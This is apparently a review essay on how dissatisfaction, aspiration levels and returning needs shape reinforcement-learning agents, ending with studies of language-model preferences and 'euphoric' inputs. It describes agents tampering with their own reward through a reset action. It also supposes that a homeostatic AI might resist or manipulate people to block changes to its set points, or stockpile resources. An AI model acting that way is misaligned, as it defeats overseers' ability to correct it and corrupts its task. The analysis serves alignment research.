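The experiments use the optimal-reward framework from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). The framework distinguishes the objective reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the subjective reward, which the agent learns from. The designer can't change the task but can give the agent any subjective reward, and chooses the one that leads to the most objective reward over the agent's life. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, applies the same idea to evolution, which favours animals whose rewards lead them to reproduce.

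An agent can find more food by learning from rewards other than food. If only food provides a reward, an agent that has never found any gets no guidance from it. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) note that a different reward can make up for an agent's limitations, such as too little computing power to plan perfectly.

Dubey and colleagues gave their agents the subjective reward

f = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ).

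Here r is the objective reward for the latest step, Q is the agent's estimate of the value of the action it has just taken, and ρ is its aspiration level. The weights run from 0 to 1. A plain agent uses only the first term, an expectation agent only the second and a comparison agent only the third. Because Q covers all future reward and r covers a single step, the expectation term is not quite a prediction error and is often negative even when nothing has gone wrong.

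The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of weights with a range of aspiration levels, learning rates and rates of random exploration. They scored each agent by the objective reward it collected, averaged over 100 versions of the task. They treated f as the agent's happiness at that moment, which they acknowledge is a very simple definition.

### Finding food on a grid

The basic world is a 7 by 7 grid with some internal walls. The agent starts near the bottom left corner, and the food lies near the top right. The shortest route between them takes about 12 steps, and one move in ten goes astray. The food is worth 1 for every step the agent spends on it. A few squares contain poison, worth −1, and a few are sinkholes that are very hard to leave.

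In the easiest task, the agent can stay on the food once it gets there. In a harder version, each meal sends it to a random square, so it has to learn how to reach the food from every square. In another version, the food moves to a different corner every 1,250 steps. The last version uses a grid of 13 by 13 squares and sends the agent away after each meal. The table gives the average objective reward of the best agent of each kind.

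| Task | Length of life (steps) | Plain | Expectation | Comparison | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay on the food | 2,500 | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Each meal sends the agent away | 12,500 | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves | 5,000 | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, each meal sends the agent away | 12,500 | Low | Low | 103 | 130 |

The comparison agent was also more dependable. In the easiest task, its total had a standard deviation of 219, against 645 for the plain agent, which sometimes took a long time to find the food.

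### Why dissatisfaction makes an agent explore

In a smaller example with four squares in a row, the agent starts on square 1, the food is on square 4, and every estimate starts at 0. The comparison agent has an aspiration level of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1.

On square 1 the agent receives 0, which is 0.95 short of its target, so its estimate for that action falls to −0.095. Its estimate for square 2, which it has not tried, is still 0 and therefore higher. The agent moves there, falls short of its target again, and moves on to square 3 and then square 4. The food there gives it 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, its first positive result, and it stays.

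The plain agent receives 0 on squares 1, 2 and 3, so its estimates stay at 0. On square 2 it is as likely to go back as forward, and it reaches the food only by wandering. The expectation agent has the same problem, because the reward it expects and the reward it receives are both 0.

The comparison agent has another advantage when food disappears, because it never valued the food very highly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a plain agent that has stayed on the food for a long time values staying there at 100. The comparison agent values it at 5, and an agent with both the expectation and comparison terms values it at 1.04. Suppose the food then vanishes and the agent has one untried option, with an estimate still at 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, the combined agent's estimate for staying falls below 0 after 7 steps, and the comparison agent's does so after 52. The plain agent's estimate takes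 about 690 steps to halve.

### Agents that behave the same without being dissatisfied

A plain, contented agent can make exactly the same choices as the comparison agent. Subtracting ρ from every reward lowers the value of every option by ρ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which comes to 90 when ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. A comparison agent whose estimates start at 0 therefore behaves just like a plain agent whose estimates start at 90. Both go to the squares they have tried least, the comparison agent because each empty square it visits falls short of its aspiration level, and the plain agent because it initially rates every square nearly as good as permanent food and lowers those estimates as it explores.

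*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends this equivalence to agents that store their estimates in neural networks. But Dubey and colleagues report that optimistic starting estimates alone cannot explain the benefit of comparison. The equivalence is exact when the aspiration level is fixed and the agent knows of no end to the task, so they may have tested starting estimates other than the one that matches the aspiration level.

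The equivalence fails when the agent can end the task. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) note in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* that adding a constant to every reward changes the problem in such tasks. An agent that loses 0.9 at every step has a reason to finish early, even if it finishes badly.

If we rearrange the learning rule, an agent with weight w₂ on expectations is also equivalent to one without them that learns 1 + w₂ times as fast and has a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂). With w₂ = 0.1, the discount factor drops from 0.99 to 0.9, and a reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its value instead of 90%. Such an agent gives up on an empty square sooner because it gave distant rewards too little weight to build up a high estimate of the square. Dubey and colleagues kept γ at 0.99 throughout and list the effect of discounting among the questions they did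 not study in detail. An agent with a lower discount factor and no expectation term might have done as well as their expectation agent when the food moved.

### What the agents paid for it

The expectation agent's happiness hardly changed over its life. It rose briefly on the first few visits to the food and then returned to a steady level, which Dubey and colleagues compare to the hedonic treadmill. The comparison agent was unhappy at first, while it visited empty squares, and happier once it learned where the food was.

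The comparison agent did well only with a suitable aspiration level. The best level was 0.9 when the agent could stay on the food, but 0.05 when each meal sent it away and even a skilled agent ate only occasionally. An agent whose level was too high learned poor routes and was very unhappy, while one whose level was too low was happy but achieved little. At a level of −0.1, for example, an agent gets a satisfaction of 0.1 from every step on an empty square, so it would probably never find the food. The most successful agents were moderately unhappy at least some of the time.

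Dubey and colleagues examined a version of the large grid in which each meal sent the agent back to the start, and found that even an aspiration level of 0.001 made the agent avoid the food. The agent passed through the starting squares so often that the small disappointments there added up, and eating led back to them. One agent took three steps to reach the food from the square beside it, instead of one. The expectation term prevented this aversion. Once the agent expected something bad from the starting squares, a reward of 0 was better than expected, which kept the value of those squares from falling too far.

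### Aspiration levels that change

In these first experiments, the aspiration level stayed where the designer had set it. Dubey and colleagues then lowered it by 10% halfway through the agent's life on the large grid, and the average reward rose from 132 to 145. They write that this also beat the combination of expectation and comparison, but they give an average of 145 for both.

They studied changing aspirations more closely with simulated slot machines. Each machine had ten arms, and an agent pulled one arm at a time for 5,000 steps. Rewards varied from pull to pull around each arm's average. The table gives the average total reward for a plain agent, a comparison agent with a fixed aspiration level, and one whose level changed.

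| Machine | Plain | Fixed level | Changing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best arm averages 1, others between −1 and 0.9 | 4,384 | 4,649 | 4,796 |
| Best arm averages 1, others between 0.87 and 0.97 | 4,792 | 4,786 | 4,791 |
| Arms of the first machine reshuffled halfway | 4,191 | 4,561 | 4,559 |
| All arms drift constantly | 32,220 | 30,880 | 34,609 |

On the first machine, the best changing level rose from 2 to 3.5 over the first 200 steps. The best fixed level was also 3.5, far above the average reward from any arm. Even the best arm typically gave an agent with that level about 2.5 less than its target, and would do so for the rest of its life. Yet the agent ended up choosing that arm as reliably as the plain agent did, because the target lowered the value of every arm it tried by the same amount.

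On the machine with ten similar arms, the comparison agents were just as dissatisfied and gained nothing from it. Dubey and colleagues relate this to the "paradox of choice", the idea that having many options can leave people less satisfied without helping them choose better.

The result from the drifting machine should worry someone who wants a contented AI. The agent that collected the most reward there started with an aspiration level of 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 at every step. By the end its aspiration level had passed 26, while its rewards over its whole life averaged about 7, and it had become steadily less happy. Dubey and colleagues describe this as a separation of liking from wanting, because the agent keeps pursuing new options without liking what it gets.

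Unlike a fixed target, a rising target makes an arm more attractive the longer the agent neglects it. If the agent last pulled an arm 100 steps ago, it judged the result against a target 0.5 lower than the current one, so the arm looks almost 0.5 better than it would if the agent tried it now. This helps when a bad arm may have become good, but it would also draw the agent away from an arm that had stayed good.

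The designer's search fixed the schedule of targets in advance, so an agent's target would have risen just as fast if the agent had earned nothing. This differs from people, whose income aspirations rise as their incomes do. Dubey and colleagues leave it to later research to study agents that set their own aspirations or compare themselves with others.

### Why evolution might favour relative happiness

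In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, the economists Rayo and Becker (2007) offer a different explanation of why people judge their circumstances by a moving standard. They argue that relative happiness helps people tell good options from slightly worse ones.

Rayo and Becker start from two limits on the brain. Happiness has a minimum and a maximum, and people can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small. Suppose a gatherer is choosing between a tree that yields about 100 fruit and one that yields about 101, and she can't detect differences of less than 0.01 on a happiness scale from 0 to 1. If the scale has to cover harvests from 0 to 1,000, the trees differ by 0.001 and she can't tell which is better. If it covers only harvests from 95 to 105, they differ by 0.1 and the choice is easy. But a scale that narrow has to move when conditions change,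 which Rayo and Becker compare to the pupil of an eye opening in the dark.

In their model, the most useful scale is as narrow as possible. Happiness jumps from its minimum to its maximum at a single reference point, which is the harvest to be expected from someone who makes the best choice. The reference point should use all the information that helps to predict that harvest. If good and bad conditions persist from one period to the next, the best predictor is the person's own last harvest, and she is happy only if she beats it. If neighbours share the same weather, their average harvest is the best predictor, and she is happy only if she does better than they do. Where both apply, the reference point is

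own last harvest + change in the neighbours' average harvest.

A person whose neighbour suddenly becomes richer is unhappy at first, but gets used to it if the gap stays the same. Once everyone is making the best choices, happiness depends only on luck, and nobody can expect to be happier for long.

The model accounts for both hedonic adaptation and comparison with others, but it derives them from assumptions about ancestral brains that would be hard to test. It also does not settle whether people try to get more because their reference point moves. Rayo and Becker's gatherer wants the best available harvest from the start, and the reference point only helps her to recognise it. If she understood how the reference point worked, she might do less, since a poor harvest today would lower the reference point she has to beat tomorrow.

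A computer program can usually distinguish 100 from 101 on any scale, so this argument applies less directly to AI systems. But some do have bounded rewards. According to Wan and colleagues, programs that learn to play Atari games commonly treat every reward as −1, 0 or 1 to keep learning stable. Dubey and colleagues argue that relative rewards could have been useful even without such limits, because they speed up learning.

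### Would training select for restless AI systems?

The best evidence that selection might favor dissatisfaction in AI comes from simulations where conditions changed. When the food moved, the comparison agent collected more than three times as much as the plain agent, and when the payoffs of all the arms drifted, the agent with an ever-rising target did best. Real AI systems also face changing conditions, so developers who kept the versions that coped best might be selecting for dissatisfaction without measuring it.

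Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, show that such a reward can be learned instead of chosen from a designer's list. They used a neural network to produce an agent's subjective reward from its whole life history, and trained the network over many lives to increase the objective reward. In one task, two objects worth 1 and −1 swapped values every 250 rounds. The network learned to give the agent negative rewards for its successful behaviour a few rounds before each swap. This made the agent less committed to its favourite object and quicker to switch to the other.

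But the same method produced a contented agent where contentment worked better. In a task with one hidden goal that stayed in place throughout the agent's life, the learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new squares until it found the goal, and then to keep returning to it without exploring further. Training seems to favour as much restlessness as the task rewards. Sun and colleagues found that the opposite adjustment, adding a constant to every reward, makes an agent stick to what it knows. This helped agents that had to learn from a fixed set of records and couldn't test their guesses.

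Agents can also explore in many other ways. On the first slot machine, a standard method that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimated value scored 4,876, more than any comparison agent, although it did worse than them after the reshuffle. Zheng and colleagues found that a network with memory, trained directly to do well over a whole life, outperformed agents that learned from their special reward. The special reward did better only when the researchers changed the agents' controls or learning method. A system with memory can detect that conditions have changed and respond without having been dissatisfied beforehand.

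Large, constant dissatisfaction can also hurt performance. Wan and colleagues shifted every reward by 100, up or down, in simulated robot tasks, and almost all of their neural-network agents performed far worse. An adapting baseline of the kind Naik and colleagues used removed the problem and improved or maintained the agents' performance even without the shift.

Dubey and colleagues' agents are very different from modern AI systems. They keep a separate estimate for every action on every square and cannot apply what they learn about one square to another. They also can't plan, which makes an extra incentive to explore unusually valuable. The researchers urge caution about applying the results to real situations.

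They also scored each agent on all the food it collected over its life, including while it was learning, whereas a developer who releases a system with fixed weights cares mainly about how it behaves after training. Dissatisfaction might help such a system find a good strategy during training without becoming part of that strategy, just as the comparison agent in the four squares stopped searching when it reached the food. Selection for lasting restlessness is more likely if the system has to keep learning after release.

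Even then, training could select for two different habits. One is leaving an option that has become worse, which is compatible with contentment if the supply is reliable. The other is leaving an option that has not become worse, as the agent with the ever-rising target eventually would. Both habits would help on a drifting machine, so developers can't use good performance there to distinguish them. They could find out more by giving a system a steady supply of everything it needs and watching whether it keeps looking for alternatives.

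## Artificial agents whose needs grow back

Dubey and colleagues' foragers were dissatisfied because their rewards fell short of a target. An animal can also become dissatisfied because it gets hungry again, even though its standards haven't changed. Researchers have built artificial agents whose needs return in this way, and some recommend them as a safer design than agents that always try to get more.

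### Reward for relieving a need

In most reinforcement learning, a meal that pays 1 pays 1 however much the agent has already eaten. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, make the value of a meal depend on how hungry the agent is. Their agent has one or more internal quantities, such as water or body temperature, each with a set point. The drive, D, measures how far these quantities are from their set points. Homeostatic reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive:

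reward = D before − D after.

Suppose water is the only need and the drive, D, is the square of the shortfall. An agent that is 6 units short has a drive of 36. A drink of 3 units cuts the drive to 9, which gives a reward of 27, and a second drink cuts it to 0, for a reward of 9. A third takes the agent 3 units past its set point, which raises the drive to 9 again and gives a reward of −9. Unlike the satisfied agent in the first section, this agent is worse off with a surplus.

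Squaring the shortfall also makes the agent cautious. When it is 6 units short, a certain 3 units gives a reward of 27, while a coin flip between 6 units and nothing gives 36 or 0, which averages 18. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent likewise learned to prefer a place with a steady food supply to a riskier one with the same average.

An agent that collects as much of this reward as it can will also stay as close as it can to its set points. If D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later and γ the discount factor, the total reward is

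(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change D₀, so it does best by keeping all the later drives small. This holds only with discounting. With γ = 1, the total reward over a day is the first drive minus the last, so the agent could go thirsty all day without reducing that total, as long as it drank before midnight.

In the original theory, the agent's needs did not return by themselves. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. They added processes that change the agent's internal state even when it does nothing, and fatigue that forces it to rest. The agent had to learn how its simulated body worked and, because its desires now regenerated, keep acting to stay near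 its set points.

Homeostatic agents can also act before a need appears. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after the same signal each day. Over eight days, the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day, the signal came without alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, because their bodies had begun to prepare for the drop. A simulated agent with a fixed set point learned the same response.

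When an agent can plan ahead, it is hard to tell from its behaviour whether its set point has moved. As *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) explains, some theories of the body include set points that shift to meet expected demands, but an agent with a fixed set point can behave in much the same way by planning ahead. An AI system that starts taking more than it needs may have come to want more, or it may expect a shortage.

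### Bounded goals as a safety proposal

Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that AI agents should have homeostatic goals instead of trying to maximise anything. If every goal has a target range, and overshooting is as bad as falling short, the agent has little to gain from extreme actions. Once all its goals are in range, it is "content to remain idle".

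Pihlakas also wants agents to have several such goals at once, so that none of them can take over. Eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink. If the drive is the sum of squared shortfalls, an agent 1 unit short on each of four needs has a drive of 4, while an agent 4 units short on one need and short on no others has a drive of 16. The second agent gains most by meeting its neglected need.

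*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents eight main test environments, each a small grid in which agents look for food, water or coins. In one, the agent loses points for eating too little or too much, so an agent that eats everything it finds will fail. In another, the agent can collect unlimited gold but must not neglect food and drink to do so.

Pihlakas expects homeostatic agents to accept correction more readily than maximisers do, because they would be designed on the assumption that people may change the agents' set points. This is the weakest part of the argument. An agent that can prepare for cold weather could also foresee that a new set point would leave it dissatisfied, and try to prevent the change. Pihlakas acknowledges that getting agents to accept new targets without resisting or manipulating anyone is an open problem.

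He recognises other gaps too. A goal that is bounded at any moment can be unbounded over time, as when a person has enough novelty one day but wants more the next. A need that nothing can satisfy might take up all the agent's attention. The desire for money and protection against future risks may have no natural limit, so Hobbes's reason for accumulating power would still apply. A satisfied agent might also build a helper to guard what it has and neglect to give the helper any limits.

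### Three needs and a locked door

The case for bounded goals concerns what an agent has reason to do, but a trained agent may never learn to do what its reward gives it most reason to do. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a limit on homeostatic reward was enough to keep learning agents on their task.

The main task, DoorKey, requires an agent in a small grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent gets a reward of nearly 1 if it solves the task quickly and less if it is slow. It also has three needs, which range from 0 (fully met) to 1 and start at 0.5. Seeing a new view reduces the need to explore by 0.1. Picking something up reduces the need to grasp by up to 1, and opening or closing a door reduces the need to open by up to 1. Each need grows by g at every step.

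The set point for every need is 0, so the drive is simply the sum of the squared needs:

D = (explore)² + (grasp)² + (open)².

At the start, D = 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The agent receives the reduction in D at each step as a reward, which is negative when its needs have grown. If we add up these rewards, all the drives between the first and the last cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D before last − D last) = D₀ − D last.

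Since D can't be negative, no agent can earn more than 0.75 from relief in one attempt at the task. Discounting doesn't raise this limit, because in the earlier formula it only subtracts further amounts from D₀.

The limit means an agent can't gain by letting a need grow back and relieving it again. Suppose the need to grasp grows from 0 to 0.5. The agent loses 0.25 along the way and gets 0.25 back when it picks up the key. With discounting, it loses slightly overall, because the loss comes before the relief.

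The growth rate g determines how quickly needs grow back. A need that the agent has just met takes 160 steps to reach its maximum at g = 1/160, but only 20 steps at g = 1/20. The shortest solution to DoorKey typically takes 17 steps. Over that time, an unmet need that starts at 0.5 grows by about 0.11 at the slower rate, while at the faster rate it reaches its maximum after 10 steps.

### What happened when needs returned faster

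Metoyer trained agents at several growth rates with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. At slow rates they learned the task. As the rate increased, more of them ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, which relieved the need to grasp but got them no closer to the goal. The last column gives the lowest total reward from a good solution on any of 200 grid layouts. An agent that doesn't solve the task can get at most 0.75.

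| Growth per step (g) | Steps for a met need to fill | Runs stuck repeating | Lowest reward for a good solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/640 | 640 | 0 of 20 | 1.44 |
| 1/160 | 160 | 0 of 20 | 1.42 |
| 1/80 | 80 | 0 of 10 | 1.39 |
| 1/60 | 60 | 4 of 20 | 1.36 |
| 1/40 | 40 | 9 of 20 | 1.31 |
| 1/30 | 30 | 18 of 20 | 1.21 |
| 1/20 | 20 | 9 of 10 | 0.97 |

Solving the task earned more reward at every rate, so the agents that got stuck had failed to learn the more rewarding behaviour. At g = 1/20, the stuck agents spent about half or more of their actions picking up and dropping. This kept the need to grasp fairly low, but the need to explore averaged above 0.9 and the need to open stayed at 1. Their relief rewards totalled between −1.54 and −1.27, far below the limit of 0.75.

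Pihlakas hopes that having several needs will prevent this sort of imbalance, and Metoyer's reward favoured balance. When the need to open the door was at its maximum, opening it would have immediately given the agent a reward of almost 1. But a need at its maximum can't grow any further, so an agent that kept ignoring it received no additional penalty.

The best plan sometimes includes a repeat too. At g = 1/20, needs grow so fast on the way to the goal that the shortest route alone yields a total of 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 layouts. Dropping the key and picking it up once more brings the total above 0.75 on every layout. A single repeat is therefore not evidence of a problem, and developers would have to check whether the agent continues its task afterwards.

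Fast-returning needs did not always cause agents to get stuck. PPO scores an action by its advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than predicted. Metoyer's standard setup also used advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in each small batch of experience to a common spread. This can give small, frequent rewards a large influence when large ones are rare. At g = 1/40, across three sizes of relief reward, 27 of 60 runs with normalisation got stuck. Without it, none of 60 did, and all of them solved the task. In a later comparison at the same rate, 9 of 20 runs got stuck with normalisation and none of 20 without it.

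Metoyer does not recommend turning normalisation off. Agents with no needs, rewarded only for reaching the goal, solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with normalisation and in none of 20 without it. Turning it off also doesn't always stop agents from repeating themselves. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for each event, with no limit on the total, agents in all 20 runs without normalisation collected the bonus over and over.

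In a second task, KeyCorridor, the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a ball. Every run solved it, even at g = 1/20. Agents at that rate typically peaked at 28 key pick-ups per attempt early in training, but almost all later stopped picking up the key repeatedly. The agents learned this task quickly, which may have helped.

Metoyer also suspected that agents got stuck because they fell into the habit before they found the goal. To test this, Metoyer started some agents in the same room as the goal early in training. Ten of 20 still got stuck, compared with 9 of 20 without this help, so it remains unclear why fast growth is linked to repetition.

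These experiments give little sign that selection for performance would favour needs that return. Agents whose needs grew back at g = 1/160 first solved the task after about 312,000 training steps, compared with about 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew back, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit of the needs came from the one-off rewards for finding the key and opening the door.

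### An action that meets every need at once

In further runs, Metoyer took one of the agent's seven actions, which normally does nothing, and made it reset all three needs to 0. An agent that uses this action is tampering with its own reward, which researchers call wireheading. The limit of 0.75 still applies. The best plan is to use the action once or twice and also solve the task, which yields a reward of at least 1.46.

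The agents did not learn this plan. Across two growth rates, with and without normalisation, 2 of 80 runs with the reset action solved DoorKey, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, none of the 20 runs with the reset action solved the task, compared with all 20 without it.

The drive of the agents that failed averaged between 0.02 and 0.04, down from 0.75 at the start, and they collected 93–96% of the maximum possible reward from relief. But their behaviour as a whole was close to random, and they weren't pressing reset compulsively. They pressed it on 6–19% of steps in three of the four settings and 27% in the other, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random.

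Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that random behaviour was already enough to keep agents' needs low. An agent acting at random presses reset about 91 times in 640 steps, so it gets nearly all the available relief before it has learned anything, while the reward for reaching the goal comes too rarely for it to learn much from. This would explain why letting agents relieve their own needs was worse than giving them no relief. With normalisation and g = 1/160, 1 of 20 runs solved the task when agents had the reset action, compared with 11 of 20 when they had no needs.

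Penalizing the reset action changed the result. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs solved the task, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. Seven of those 20 still pressed reset at least once per attempt, so the penalty restored task performance without eliminating tampering. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed at the 0.1 penalty, one of several predictions that turned out wrong.

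The experiments used two simple tasks and one learning algorithm, so the particular rates and prices won't carry over to other systems. They do show that limited reward can fail to teach an agent its task even when the agent still has good reason to do it. Keeping such an agent satisfied made it useless, though it had no opportunity to do anything dangerous in these grid worlds.

### Needs that return and needs that escalate

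None of Metoyer's agents came to want more over time. The set points stayed at 0 and the growth rate was constant throughout each run, so an agent that had relieved a need a hundred times needed no more relief than one that had done so once. Even the agents that kept picking up the key were responding to a desire that returned without escalating.

*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated agent whose desire does escalate. Each dose of cocaine raises an internal quantity towards its set point, and the quantity falls again as the body eliminates the drug. Each dose also raises the set point slightly, and time without the drug slowly lowers it. A higher set point takes more of the drug to maintain, because the body eliminates more per hour when more of the drug is present. If the body eliminates 10% an hour,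 staying at 10 units takes 1 unit an hour, and staying at 20 units takes 2.

The model reproduced a well-known result from experiments on rats. Rats that could give themselves cocaine for one hour a day took a low and stable amount, while those with six hours a day took more and more over the following days. In the simulation, intake escalated when access exceeded three hours a day. To see why, suppose the set point rises by 7 units for every hour of access and falls by 1 unit for every other hour. Three hours of access raise it by 21, and the other 21 hours lower it by 21. One hour raises it by 7, which the other 23 hours are enough to cancel. Six hours raise it by 42 and leave only 18 hours for recovery, so it climbs by 24 a day until it reaches the model's maximum.

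The same agent can have a stable desire or an escalating one, depending on how much it gets and how long it has to recover. A developer who tests a system with only a small allowance might see a desire that simply returns each day, and miss that a larger allowance could move the set point.

Restricting the supply affects the two kinds of desire differently. In the cocaine model, limiting access to an hour a day gradually lowers both the set point and the amount the agent takes, although five weeks were not enough for a full recovery. A need with a fixed set point does not shrink. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that received 1 gram of food for each press of a lever and then, without warning, only an eighth of a gram. After an initial burst of pressing, it settled at a higher rate than before the cut. If an AI system's needs had fixed set points, cutting its allowance would not teach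 it to want less, and it might work harder to get the old amount.

An agent that has gone without will take more at first whether or not its needs are escalating, so an initial burst is not evidence of escalation. The better evidence is the rate of consumption it settles into afterwards. Its need has only returned if it goes back to its earlier rate, but its set point has probably risen if it settles at a higher rate after every generous period.

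The set point in the cocaine model could rise because its designers wrote a rule that raised it, and Metoyer's program had no such rule. A system that learned its preferences in training might have no explicit set point, and further training could change how much it wants without anyone writing a rule for that.

### Supplying needs that return

To stay content, an AI whose needs grow back requires a continuing supply of whatever meets them, and the growth rate determines how large and how frequent that supply must be. Suppose someone fully relieves one of the needs in Metoyer's task every ten steps. At a growth rate of g = 1/160, the need reaches 0.06 before each delivery and adds 0.004 to the drive. At g = 1/20, it reaches 0.5 and adds 0.25. The need grows eight times as fast but adds 64 times as much to the drive, because the drive depends on the square of the need. More frequent deliveries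 would keep the drive lower, but larger ones would not, because each delivery already meets the need completely.

The growth rate also determines how long developers have to repair a failed supply. A fully satisfied agent with no other concerns would have nothing left to lose after 160 steps at the slower rate and after 20 at the faster one. Developers who can choose the rate therefore have good reason to make it slow, and Metoyer's results suggest that this would sacrifice little performance.

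A homeostatic agent that can learn to prepare for cold could also learn which events come before a cut in its supply, and start building a reserve when it notices one. The animals' temperatures rose on the ninth day even though no alcohol followed, and an AI system could similarly build a reserve in response to a false alarm. The agent is penalised for overshooting its set point, which discourages it from consuming too much in advance. But this doesn't discourage it from storing things outside itself for later, unless its designers penalise that as well.

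Developers must also be able to maintain the supply. In one of Pihlakas's test environments, food grows back more slowly as it becomes scarce and not at all once it is gone. An agent whose needs never increase can still use up such a supply by eating too fast, and several agents can use it up even if each takes only a modest share.

Letting a system satisfy itself would leave it no reason to doubt its supply, but it could also ruin the system's work, as Metoyer's reset action did. Agents could use that action at any time without penalty. In DoorKey, subtracting a small penalty from the agent's reward for using it fixed the problem. If a system instead had to give up something it could collect, such as money or computing time, it would have a reason to accumulate it. Deliveries on a fixed schedule, which the system can neither trigger nor store, would avoid both problems, provided they arrive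 faster than the need returns.

If nobody designed a system's needs, developers would have to measure how fast those needs return. They could give the system as much as it will take, record how long it goes before seeking more, and repeat this many times. They can plan a regular supply if the interval and the amount stay constant, but no fixed schedule will keep the system satisfied for long if the interval shortens or the amount grows from one round to the next.

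## Language models offered experiences they prefer

Researchers have to infer the preferences of today's language models from their answers and choices, because nobody wrote set points or growth rates for needs into the models. So far, they have found fairly consistent preferences for some experiences over others, but it is still unclear whether these preferences weaken, return or grow with repetition. In the best-known experiment, models kept going back to images they preferred, but an unchanging preference could also explain this.

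### Measuring functional wellbeing

The main study is the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), in which Richard Ren and colleagues tested 56 models. They measured functional wellbeing, meaning the behaviour and internal states by which a system treats some things as good or bad for it. The term does not imply that the system is conscious.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes the method. The researchers put two transcripts into a model's context, in a format that made it look as though the model had taken part in both conversations, and asked which experience had made it happier or less sad. They did this for many pairs, including pairs of images and audio clips, and then looked for scores that would predict the answers. Each experience has an average value μ and a spread σ, and in the standard version of this model the chance of choosing A over B is

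P(A over B) = Φ((μ of A − μ of B) / √(σ² of A + σ² of B)),

where Φ turns the gap into a probability, with a gap of 0 giving 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a score of 0.70 for coding and −0.33 for tedious tasks. If σ were 1 for both, it would choose coding about 77% of the time.

The choices reveal only differences between scores. Adding 5 to every μ would leave the predictions unchanged, so the choices can't show whether tedious tasks are bad for the model or just less good than coding. Ren and colleagues used another technique to find a zero point between good and bad experiences. (One way is to compare bundles, since adding a good experience should make a bundle more attractive and adding a bad one less.) Creative work scored 1.32, a conversation with a user in crisis −1.34, and an attempt to trick the model into breaking its rules −1.63.

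A score above zero means that an experience is better than nothing. It doesn't show whether the model would choose one more of it or a thousand more, so the zero point is not a point of satiation.

The researchers also asked models to rate single experiences from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the correlation between these ratings and the scores from paired choices averaged 0.47, and it was higher in more capable models. In twelve models with public weights, the team predicted choices from the model's internal activity almost as well as from the fitted scores (82.9% correct, against 84.6%). So the ratings and choices probably measure something in common. This could be a state that is good or bad for the system, or an idea of what a helpful assistant would enjoy, which larger models might portray more consistently.

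Ren and colleagues gave models a command that ended the conversation. Models were more likely to use it in conversations with low scores, though this link was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams suggests that a model may instead have learned which topics are inappropriate, and so may both end those conversations and describe them as sad. He also notes that the team did not test a command to prolong a good conversation. That test would have been more relevant to contentment, because a model that leaves bad conversations may have no desire to prolong good ones.

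All these measures give an experience one score, whether the model is having it for the first time or the fiftieth. The paper compares models' low scores for crisis conversations to compassion fatigue, the exhaustion of people who care for others. *Deconstruct* (2026), a commentary generated by a language model, raises this problem with the comparison. Fatigue builds up over time, and a low score doesn't show that anything has built up.

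### Euphorics and the four doors

Ren and colleagues also created inputs optimised to raise measured wellbeing, which they call euphorics. Some are texts, and others are images that look like noise to people. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, the images raised the share of positive experiences in a standard set of conversations from 79.3% to 96.3%, and raised models' ratings of their own happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7. The images did not meaningfully reduce the models' performance on standard tests. An image optimised for one model had little or no effect on another.

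One of the texts, for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, lists sunlight, fresh bread and good friends, and ends "now, in this moment, enough". But a model can prefer a description of having enough without being satisfied itself. Models also ranked euphoric images above statements such as "cancer is cured". Even a very strong preference can be satiable, as the need for air is, so this ranking shows how strongly models prefer one image to the alternatives but not whether a second image would add anything.

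The experiment that came closest to testing appetite was a game with four doors. One led to euphoric images, one to pleasant ordinary images, one to unpleasant ordinary images, and one to images optimised to lower measured wellbeing. The model started without this information. It had to try the doors in the first four rounds and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models chose the euphoric door 61%, 82% and 78% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random choice.

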